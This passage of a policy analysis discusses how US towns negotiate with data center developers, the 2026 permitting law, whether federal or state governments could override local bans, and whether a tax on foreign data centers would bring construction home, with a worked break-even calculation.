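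The promise on secrecy could matter more to residents than the money. Hawkins (2026) reports in *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* that a project in Boyce, Louisiana, surprised residents after nondisclosure agreements hid a technology company's negotiations with several state and local officials. But a company can stop using these agreements and still disclose very little. Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued over two prospective Google data centers in Minnesota, told Levy and Huamani that she saw more public relations from Google but no more disclosure of critical details.

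None of these announcements is binding on its own, and a town cannot sue Amazon for breaking a promise on its website, but some become enforceable through other means. If Google does not apply for a property tax abatement, it owes the tax like any other owner. Latitude Media describes the special power rates that many utilities now charge data centers as essentially binding versions of the White House pledge. State law can also make such commitments binding. According to *Data Centers Work* (Everett, 2026), the largest new data centers in Alabama have had to cover the full added cost of serving them since October 1, including new power plants and fuel, and state regulators review each contract. The local funds become enforceable only when a company signs a contract with a particular community.

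### Whether a town should take the money

One argument for a deal is that people who live nearby put up with the noise and traffic while the benefits go mostly to customers elsewhere, and a payment can correct some of that. A town that refuses may get nothing and still hear the fans if the developer builds just over the boundary. A contract can also include terms that a zoning code cannot, such as a commitment to a particular cooling system at a particular site.

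Tax revenue can be worth more than any negotiated payment. Data Centers Work, a nonprofit founded in November to defend the industry, says data centers supply 38 percent of the county budget in Loudoun County, Virginia, and return $26 for every dollar of services they use. Loudoun has cut its residential property tax rate every year for a decade. A county with one project is unlikely to gain as much. In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, a more ordinary example, construction of a single data center raised sales tax revenue by 10 percent, and the parish cut tax rates for residents and businesses.

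Critics reply that the two sides are badly matched. *No Buildout for Billionaires* (Local Progress, 2026), a guide for local officials who want to slow or stop data centers, accuses companies of "bullying localities" and argues that the promised benefits rarely arrive. The claim about benefits is too strong, given the revenue in Loudoun, but small governments do know less than the companies they bargain with. *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reviewed ten agreements between developers and local governments, and its researchers had to file public records requests to find some of them. Councils that cannot see what other towns received have little idea what to ask for. Even officials with years of data center experience told the researchers they had learned about community benefits agreements only in the previous six months.

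Towns had more bargaining power in late 2026 than before because local refusals had made sites harder to find. An executive at BaRupOn, a company that develops data center campuses, said of local communities that "it's impossible to build without them."

At Trump's figure of $10,000 per person, paying all of the roughly 2,000 residents of Saline Township, Michigan, would cost $20 million, or about 0.125% of the $16 billion project there. In a city of 500,000, the same payment would cost $5 billion. Paying every resident is therefore cheap only where few people live, which gives developers another reason to choose small rural communities. Local governments there are also likely to have the fewest lawyers.

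A deal with one town does little for its neighbors. Noise, traffic and power lines cross municipal boundaries, and a regional grid can spread the cost of new power plants over several states. Brookwood's agreement gives two neighboring cities part of the payments, which helps, but a town negotiating alone has no reason to ask for that. No local agreement can address higher electricity bills, because state and federal regulators decide who pays them.

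Most of the payments that critics call bribes are not bribes under the law. A developer can lawfully pay a town under a public contract, though paying a council member for a vote is a crime. The complaint has more force when individuals get cash only if a project is approved, because people who live miles away can then outvote the few who live next to the site and receive the same amount. It would be fairer to pay the closest homes more, or to require that the money go to schools or roads however people vote.

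The Constitution also limits how far towns can follow Trump's advice to "make them pay." Since 1987, the Supreme Court has held that a government demanding something in return for a land-use permit must show a connection to the project's effects. It later added that the demand must be roughly proportional to those effects, and in 2013 it applied both tests to demands for money. A town could probably justify charging for a road that construction trucks will damage, but it would struggle to justify a flat $10,000 for every resident if the developer objected. Developers who want goodwill rarely object, so the limit matters most when a town asks for more than the company wants to give.

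Officials told the Federation of American Scientists that an agreement should supplement a zoning ordinance because it cannot fill a gap in one. Several knew of no data center that had ever shut down, so the clauses that require a company to clear the site afterward appear to be untested.

Payments are best suited to objections about harms with a dollar value, such as a damaged road or a fall in property values, and are unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to AI itself. Some of the people the Federation interviewed said complaints had broadened over the previous six to twelve months from specific problems, like noise, to opposition to data centers in general.

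### The permitting law

Congress addressed the delays that come after a community approves a data center. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the nearly 500-page Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, and two Republicans voted against it. The House approved it 249–176 on December 1, with the support of 46 Democrats (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Trump signed it on December 3 (The White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*). Supporters had reason to hurry because a similar bill was less likely to pass once Democrats took control in January.

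The law covers power plants, transmission lines, pipelines, solar farms and other large projects. Congress had already set deadlines in 2023 for federal environmental reviews, allowing one year for a short assessment and two for a full impact statement. Blum reports that the new law narrows what reviews must cover, speeds up permitting schedules and makes it harder for a president to cancel permits already granted. It also cuts the time opponents have to sue from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The general limit for suits against the federal government is six years. A neighborhood group that takes several months to organize and find a lawyer could miss the 150-day deadline.

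The law also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, and requires utilities to report their sales to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). States can use the revenue to lower other customers' rates. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a sponsor of the bill, cited an estimate that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy.

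That extra $35 billion comes to a little over $2 a month for each of the country's roughly 130 million households, and they would have to share it with businesses. The amount is small compared with the increases that forecasters expect in household bills. Before the vote, two academics, J. Mijin Cha and Kevin Kircher, argued in a memo to congressional staff, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (2026), that the bill would speed up data centers against voters' wishes and do little or nothing for affordability. Still, a federal requirement is a real advance on the voluntary White House pledge. How much of an advance depends on the rules that regulators write and on how much authority they have, because states control most retail electricity rates.

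Neither the law's supporters nor its critics describe any provision that overrides local zoning. The critics would surely have objected to one, but their complaints concern other things. The Sierra Club said the bill "strips away power from communities and Tribes", but the changes it cited were to environmental reviews and lawsuits. The law creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which will offer local governments technical advice. Good advice could help councils negotiate better, but it might also lead them to turn down more projects.

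Local governments may have less control over the power lines. The law expands federal authority over interstate transmission, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). A county could refuse to rezone a field for a data center and still have to accept a line that supplies one in the next county. That would only partly satisfy people who object to both, such as the residents of Eagle Rock.

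Faster permits won't help a developer in Monterey Park, California, where voters have banned data centers. They will help most in the more common case, where a community is willing to host a data center but is waiting for electricity.

### Could Washington override a local ban?

Congress could probably override local bans. Data centers serve customers across the country, so Congress can regulate them as part of interstate commerce, and a valid federal law prevails over a county ordinance. Congress could make bans unenforceable, or it could give the decision to a federal agency, as it did for interstate gas pipelines. A company with federal approval for such a pipeline can take private land for it at a price set by a court. The Constitution does not, however, let Congress order a county board to vote for a rezoning.

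No existing law gives federal agencies power over the zoning of private land, so they cannot override local zoning on their own. They could attach conditions to federal grants, but only within limits that Congress has set.

Trump has not asked Congress for such a power. In December 2025 he ordered his advisers to draft a law overriding many state rules on AI, but told them to leave out state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The bills that made progress in 2026 concerned permits and power costs. Other members of Congress proposed a national pause and a ban on data centers on public land. From January, Democrats who promised voters tighter limits will hold many more seats, so a federal override looks unlikely before 2029.

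### The precedent of cell towers

If Congress did act, it might copy what it did for cell towers. Many towns resisted towers in the 1990s, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 left the zoning decisions with them but restricted how they could decide:

- A locality may not prohibit wireless service, or regulate towers so strictly that it has the same effect.
- It must decide within a reasonable time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later set this at 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower.
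- It must put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence.
- It may not refuse because of radio emissions that meet federal limits.

A company that loses has 30 days to sue. In 2018 the FCC also ruled that federal law forbids most moratoria on telecommunications equipment.

The deadlines and the requirement for written reasons would transfer easily to data centers. Under a 150-day limit, Seattle could not keep its moratorium until June 2027, and a council that refused a project would need better evidence than residents' anger at a crowded meeting. Little would change for councils that already keep careful records.

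The rule against prohibiting service would be much less useful for data centers. A phone needs a tower within a few miles, so a town that bans towers leaves its residents without a signal. Residents of a town that bans data centers can still use AI, because the computers can be hundreds of miles away. Congress would have to protect the buildings themselves, which is harder to justify to the people living beside them.

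The rule on radio emissions works because the FCC already sets a national safety limit. There is no national limit on the noise from a data center's fans or the water it draws from a town's wells, and a single water limit would not suit both desert and river towns. Congress would need to set noise and water standards first or let localities keep refusing projects on those grounds.

Cell tower rules also conflict with Trump's advice that communities demand payments. In 2018 the FCC limited what localities can charge for small antennas to roughly what the antennas cost them. A similar limit for data centers would rule out most of the payments he has told communities to demand.

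### Federal land

Private companies can avoid county zoning without a new law by building on federal land, but they must still follow state environmental rules. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden of Oregon pushed to amend the permitting bill to ban data centers on public lands, but the Senate adopted no amendments from rank-and-file members, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

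Most federal land is poorly located for data centers. The federal government owns about 80 percent of Nevada but only about 2 percent of Texas and 1 percent of Ohio, where voters passed most of November's bans. Much of the western land is also far from large power lines and short of water. Federal sites could hold a few very large campuses but could not replace the private land that developers have been losing in the Midwest.

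### State override

State governments have the simplest way to override a local ban, because local governments get their zoning powers from the state. A legislature can usually take those powers back with an ordinary law.

A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and other land-use rules to large data centers that the state has certified. The host county receives 30 percent of the property tax from such a project, and most of the rest goes to the state. When Trump said on November 20 that companies could always go to West Virginia, he was right in the sense that local governments there have little power to refuse them. Residents may still object, however. People in Tucker County had already organized against a gas-fired power plant meant to supply a data center.

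Michigan has tried a milder approach for wind, solar and battery projects. Under a 2023 law, the developer of a large project can apply to the state's utility commission if local rules are stricter than the state's, but must then pay the local government $2,000 per megawatt. If Michigan extended this to data centers, the developer of a 1,400 MW site like the one in Saline Township would owe $2.8 million, far less than the $20 million that Trump's $10,000 checks would cost there. A legislature could set the rate higher, and a fixed rate would spare small towns from negotiating one.

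Few states seem likely to copy West Virginia soon. Most of the governors elected in November want tighter rules on data centers. In 2026, the governors of Texas and New York paused projects that some localities were willing to accept.

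## Would a tax on foreign data centers bring construction home?

A tax on foreign data centers can bring construction home only if the company would otherwise build abroad and can find an American site instead. Trump said Google planned a data center in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. A tax would not make those permits easier to get, so his account casts doubt on the second condition.

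A company that an American town turns away can try another American site, build abroad or wait. The tax would make only building abroad less attractive, so its effect depends on how many companies would otherwise go abroad and what they would do instead.

### Where refused projects go

Developers that meet local opposition often stay in the same area. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby. Three months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building its Fairwater site, approved plans for 15 more of the company's data centers. CRG, the developer that withdrew from St. Charles, Missouri, later proposed a $6 billion data center in Festus, on the other side of St. Louis. In Arizona, the Tucson city council refused in August 2025 to annex the site of Project Blue,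 a data center that would have used city water. The developer kept the land, which lies outside the city, and switched to a cooling design that needs much less water.

None of the three left its state. A developer that did would have to build new relationships with a utility and contractors. The IEA found in 2025 that most new data centers were going up near large cities and other data centers, according to BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*. Three cases are too few to show how often refused projects survive. Developers rarely announce that one project replaces another, and secrecy about tenants makes the connection hard to trace.

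Evidence that refusals drive projects abroad is weaker. Trump attributed the best-known example, Google's project in Finland, to refusals, but Google gave other reasons. Foreign governments also compete for data centers. Brookings lists cheap energy, quick permits and large subsidies among the incentives they offer, and Gulf investment funds have put money into AI companies that need capital. These incentives would tempt some companies even if American counties approved every proposed data center.

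Spending plans do not show companies moving construction out of the United States either. In early 2025 Microsoft said that it would spend more than half of that fiscal year's $80 billion AI data center budget in the United States. The IEA expected the United States to account for half of the world's growth in data center electricity demand, and Europe and China for most of the rest. Much of China's share belongs to Chinese companies, which the tax would not affect. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that the five largest technology companies were expected to raise their capital spending by 75 percent in 2026. With budgets growing that fast, companies can build much more abroad without reducing construction at home.

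Companies can also gain from threatening to leave, whether or not they go. In December 2024 the Biden administration was considering a proposal to give technology companies' data centers federal land, priority access to power and permission to exceed pollution limits. The companies reportedly threatened to move to the Middle East if they did not get these benefits. The American Economic Liberties Project's *The White House Must Not Give Into Big Tech’s Data Center Extortion* (2024) accused them of trying "to extort the federal government". Pat Garofalo, who runs the group's state and local policy work, said the companies had used similar tactics on states and cities for years.

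The group campaigns against corporate subsidies and relied on press reports of the threats. But it is right that companies have reason to exaggerate their willingness to leave, so such warnings are weak evidence of what they would do. At least some were serious, since Trump attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus five months later. Supporters of a tax can fairly say that it would make threats to build abroad less believable, which would strengthen Washington's bargaining position. It would help a county less, because a developer negotiating there usually threatens to go to the next county.

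### Local opposition compared with other limits

Electricity is short in many of the places where companies want to build, both in the United States and abroad. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centers worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice as much as now (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection assumes that governments carry out their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

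In some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would together need more electricity than total current peak demand, according to the IEA findings in Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can support. Many of the planned data centers will never be built, because developers often apply in several places for a single project.

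Finland's presence on that list suggests that building abroad may not save time. Its grid operator says the north has room for large customers, but Google secured its power contracts early, and companies that follow may find the spare capacity taken. According to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*, a senior Amazon figure said slow grid connections are already causing severe delays for the company's cloud division across Europe. Brookings finds that the wait for power in the United States is among the shortest in the world, so an American company that leaves may well wait longer.

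Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in grid queues, according to an IEA estimate cited in Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall*. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers. The IEA thinks annual spending on grids, now about $400 billion, has to rise by half by 2030.

The table compares local opposition with the other limits on American construction. The judgments in the last two columns are based on how each limit works, not on measurements.

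| Limit | Does building abroad avoid it? | Would the tax ease it at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Local refusal | Often, though foreign communities object too | No |
| Grid connection | In some places | No, it could lengthen American queues |
| Gas turbines and transformers | Mostly not, because the same manufacturers supply many countries | Slightly, if foreign projects order fewer |
| Advanced chips | No | Yes, if the company installs the chips at home |
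| Skilled construction workers | Yes | No, it could add to the shortage |

The supporters' best argument is that if chips are the scarcest item, every chip a company does not install in Finland can go into a data center in Ohio. But that chip also needs a finished building with power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked such buildings. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that a year later the bottleneck was still power grids, not chips. It describes 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand. Modern Power Systems lists advanced chips among the shortages, along with turbines and transformers, so the supporters' argument may hold for some companies and not others.

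Local opposition is harder to rank because it makes the other limits worse. ABC News calls it a bottleneck when it blocks municipal permits, but formal bans had held up only a small part of the capacity due in 2027. Refusals may have a larger effect by pushing developers from the places with the best power connections to sites where they have to wait for a line or generate their own electricity. In June 2026 the IEA counted 47 GW of gas-fired power planned at American data centers. Those plants need scarce turbines, and their noise and exhaust give neighbors another reason to object.

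Federal tariffs on steel and aluminum, which the administration doubled to 50 percent in 2025, make American data centers more expensive to build. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief partly funded by the technology trade group CCIA, finds that the tariffs mainly raise the cost of structural steel and cooling units. Even cooling systems made in the United States typically contain 30 to 60 percent imported parts. The tariffs don't apply to servers, so they account for only a small share of a data center's cost. But removing them would help American construction directly, while a tax on foreign data centers would help only if companies responded by building at home.

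CSIS similarly argues that a tariff raises demand for American chips but does nothing about slow permits or a shortage of trained workers for chip factories. A tax on foreign data centers would also raise demand for American sites without making more of them available.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose an American company can start sooner abroad than at home. It should build abroad if the value of starting sooner is greater than the tax plus the other extra costs of a foreign site. The tax that would leave it indifferent is:

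Break-even tax = (months saved × value of each month) − other extra costs

A hypothetical 100 MW data center costs $4 billion. Building it abroad saves 12 months, each worth $60 million to the company, but adds $100 million in costs other than the tax. The earlier start is worth $720 million, so the break-even tax is $620 million, or 15.5 percent of the $4 billion cost. The company would build abroad if the tax were 10 percent, but not if it were 20 percent.

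All these inputs are assumptions, but some can be roughly checked. CSIS estimates that everything except computing hardware costs about $10 million per megawatt and that hardware makes up about 65 percent of the total, which implies $2.9 billion for 100 MW. Epoch AI's typical cost gives $4.4 billion for 100 MW of server power, so the assumed $4 billion is toward the high end of a plausible range. The $100 million in extra costs is also reasonable. If the company owns the servers directly, nearly all of that amount comes from the faster tax deductions it would lose by putting them abroad.

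The value of a month is the least certain figure. By Heim's estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus, 100 MW can power about 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, so $60 million a month after running costs is about $1.64 per chip per hour, which a busy data center could earn. But a company loses the whole amount only if it can never make up the month's earnings, perhaps because a rival signs the customer first or the chips sit idle and age. If it can postpone its purchases and earn the same money a month later, the delay costs far less, and a much smaller tax would persuade it to build in the United States.

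The next table changes only the number of months saved.

| Months saved abroad | Value of starting sooner | Break-even tax | Share of the $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $180 million | $80 million | 2% |
| 6 | $360 million | $260 million | 6.5% |
| 12 | $720 million | $620 million | 15.5% |
| 24 | $1,440 million | $1,340 million | 33.5% |

The tax needed to keep a data center in the United States rises with the delay at the company's best American alternative, which may not be the town that refused it. If the data center could open in the next county only three months later than in Finland, a tax of just over 2 percent would be enough. If sites are so scarce that every suitable one has a two-year wait for power, the tax would have to exceed a third of the project's cost.

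A tax high enough to make the company build at home instead of abroad raises no money. At 10 percent, the company still builds abroad, pays the government $400 million, and ends up $220 million better off than if it had waited to build at home. At 20 percent, it waits to build at home and pays no tax, but nobody can use the data center during the year's delay.

Trump left open whether the tax would cover computing hardware, which makes up about 65 percent of the cost by CSIS's figure. If hardware were exempt, the tax would apply to only $1.4 billion, and the rate would have to be about 44 percent to reach the same $620 million. Companies may also doubt that the tax will take effect or outlast Trump's term. A company that sees a 50 percent chance of having to pay would treat a 31 percent tax like a 15.5 percent tax that was certain.

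Supporters of the tax can object that the calculation counts only the company's own gains and losses. If a foreign site makes it easier to steal an American model or gives the host government power over American companies, the whole country bears that risk, and the company has little reason to budget for it. Economists make the same argument for taxing pollution. The argument is sound, but it calls for a tax that varies with the danger. A site in the Gulf, within range of Iranian drones, would be taxed much more than one in Finland. Trump criticized Finland just after his administration had made it easier to send chips to the UAE.

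### Sites that serve foreign users

Some foreign data centers could not move to the United States at any tax rate. If a country requires hospitals to keep patient records within its borders, a company that wants their business needs computers there. It can pay the tax and raise its prices, rent space from a local landlord if the tax allows that, or give up the customers, but none of these options adds a data center in the United States.

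The tax would put the company at a disadvantage against local competitors that do not owe it. A 10 percent tax on the $4 billion site is $400 million. If the site's 50,000 chips run constantly for five years, the tax adds about 18 cents to the cost of each chip-hour, or 11 percent of the $1.64 in the example above. Some customers would pay the extra to keep a service they know, but a government choosing a supplier for a large contract might not.

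Serving users is a growing share of AI computing, although analysts disagree about how fast that share is growing. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that serving models will use more energy than training them from 2027 onward. It also cites an August 2025 report in which Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear, because companies may respond to higher demand by training larger models. Latency matters little for chatbots, so data residency laws and the preferences of foreign governments probably tie more computing to a place than the need to be near users does.

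Congress could address much of this objection by exempting data centers that local law requires or that mainly serve local customers. The tax would then apply mostly to training AI models, which is the work supporters most want to keep in the United States. Enforcement would be difficult because the same chips can be used to serve customers during the day and train a model at night. The tax authorities would need usage records from each site, and companies would have an incentive to overstate how much of the work was local service.

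### Who would build in their place

Local companies are the most likely to replace American ones abroad. A European or Gulf company can buy Nvidia chips, rent them to the same customers and owe no American tax. Nvidia would still make the sale, and the data center would still be abroad, but Amazon or Google would lose the business. Washington would also have less influence over who used the computers.

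Chinese cloud companies would find it harder to replace American suppliers because Huawei cannot make enough advanced chips. That shortage doesn't limit Chinese AI models, because anyone can download the leading ones and run them on Nvidia chips. So a foreign government that lost an American supplier might end up with a local data center running a Chinese model on American chips. That would be worse for American AI companies than a Google data center in Finland.

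Supporters of the tax reply that foreign competitors face shortages too. They need the same chips and transformers as Google, often have less money, and in some countries need an American export license. If they cannot expand quickly, customers not bound by data residency rules may send their requests to data centers in the United States, as Trump wants. The tax could work this way for a few years while equipment is scarce, but it would work less well once supplies recovered. It might also convince foreign governments not to rely on American companies for computing.

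### More projects for American towns

If the tax worked, American communities would receive more applications to build data centers, but perhaps not many more. Google's Finnish plan comes to about 340 MW, or 1 to 2 percent of the 20 to 30 GW that Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need by late 2027. The full Abu Dhabi campus would add 17 to 25 percent, which would matter in places that are already running out of power.

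National totals are a poor guide to how residents would react, because people organize against particular projects. A campus moved from Finland to the United States could start a fight in one county and go unnoticed in another. Relocating a project can also spread opposition, as it did in Festus. CRG came there after leaving another town where residents were angry, and a week after the city council approved its data center in the spring of 2026, voters removed every council member who was up for reelection. If the tax sent more developers looking for sites, more towns would go through this, and some would adopt bans before any developer applied. The tax could also make opposition worse, since residents who already distrust the industry may resent a federal policy meant to bring them more data centers.

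More American data centers would also mean more gas-fired power. According to Kitson's account of the IEA outlook, natural gas is projected to supply about 60 percent of the electricity for large American data centers by 2030, while renewables are projected to supply around 70 percent in the European Union. Moving a data center from Europe to the United States would therefore usually increase emissions. People living near an American site would notice the exhaust most if the developer generated its own power.

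Supporters have a good argument that the tax would help towns get more money from data center companies. In the break-even example, building abroad without a tax leaves a company $620 million better off than waiting a year to build at home. If an American town let the company start just as soon, it would pay the town up to $100 million, the extra cost of the foreign site. A tax above $620 million would make building abroad worse than waiting, so the company would pay the town up to $720 million, the full value of starting a year earlier. On these assumptions, the tax could let a town ask for about seven times as much, which fits Trump's advice to "make them pay you".

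A town could rarely collect that much, because a neighboring town might accept less. The town also has to be able to offer the earlier start. A council can approve a rezoning in one evening, but that approval does not save the developer a year if the developer is still waiting for a transformer or a power line.
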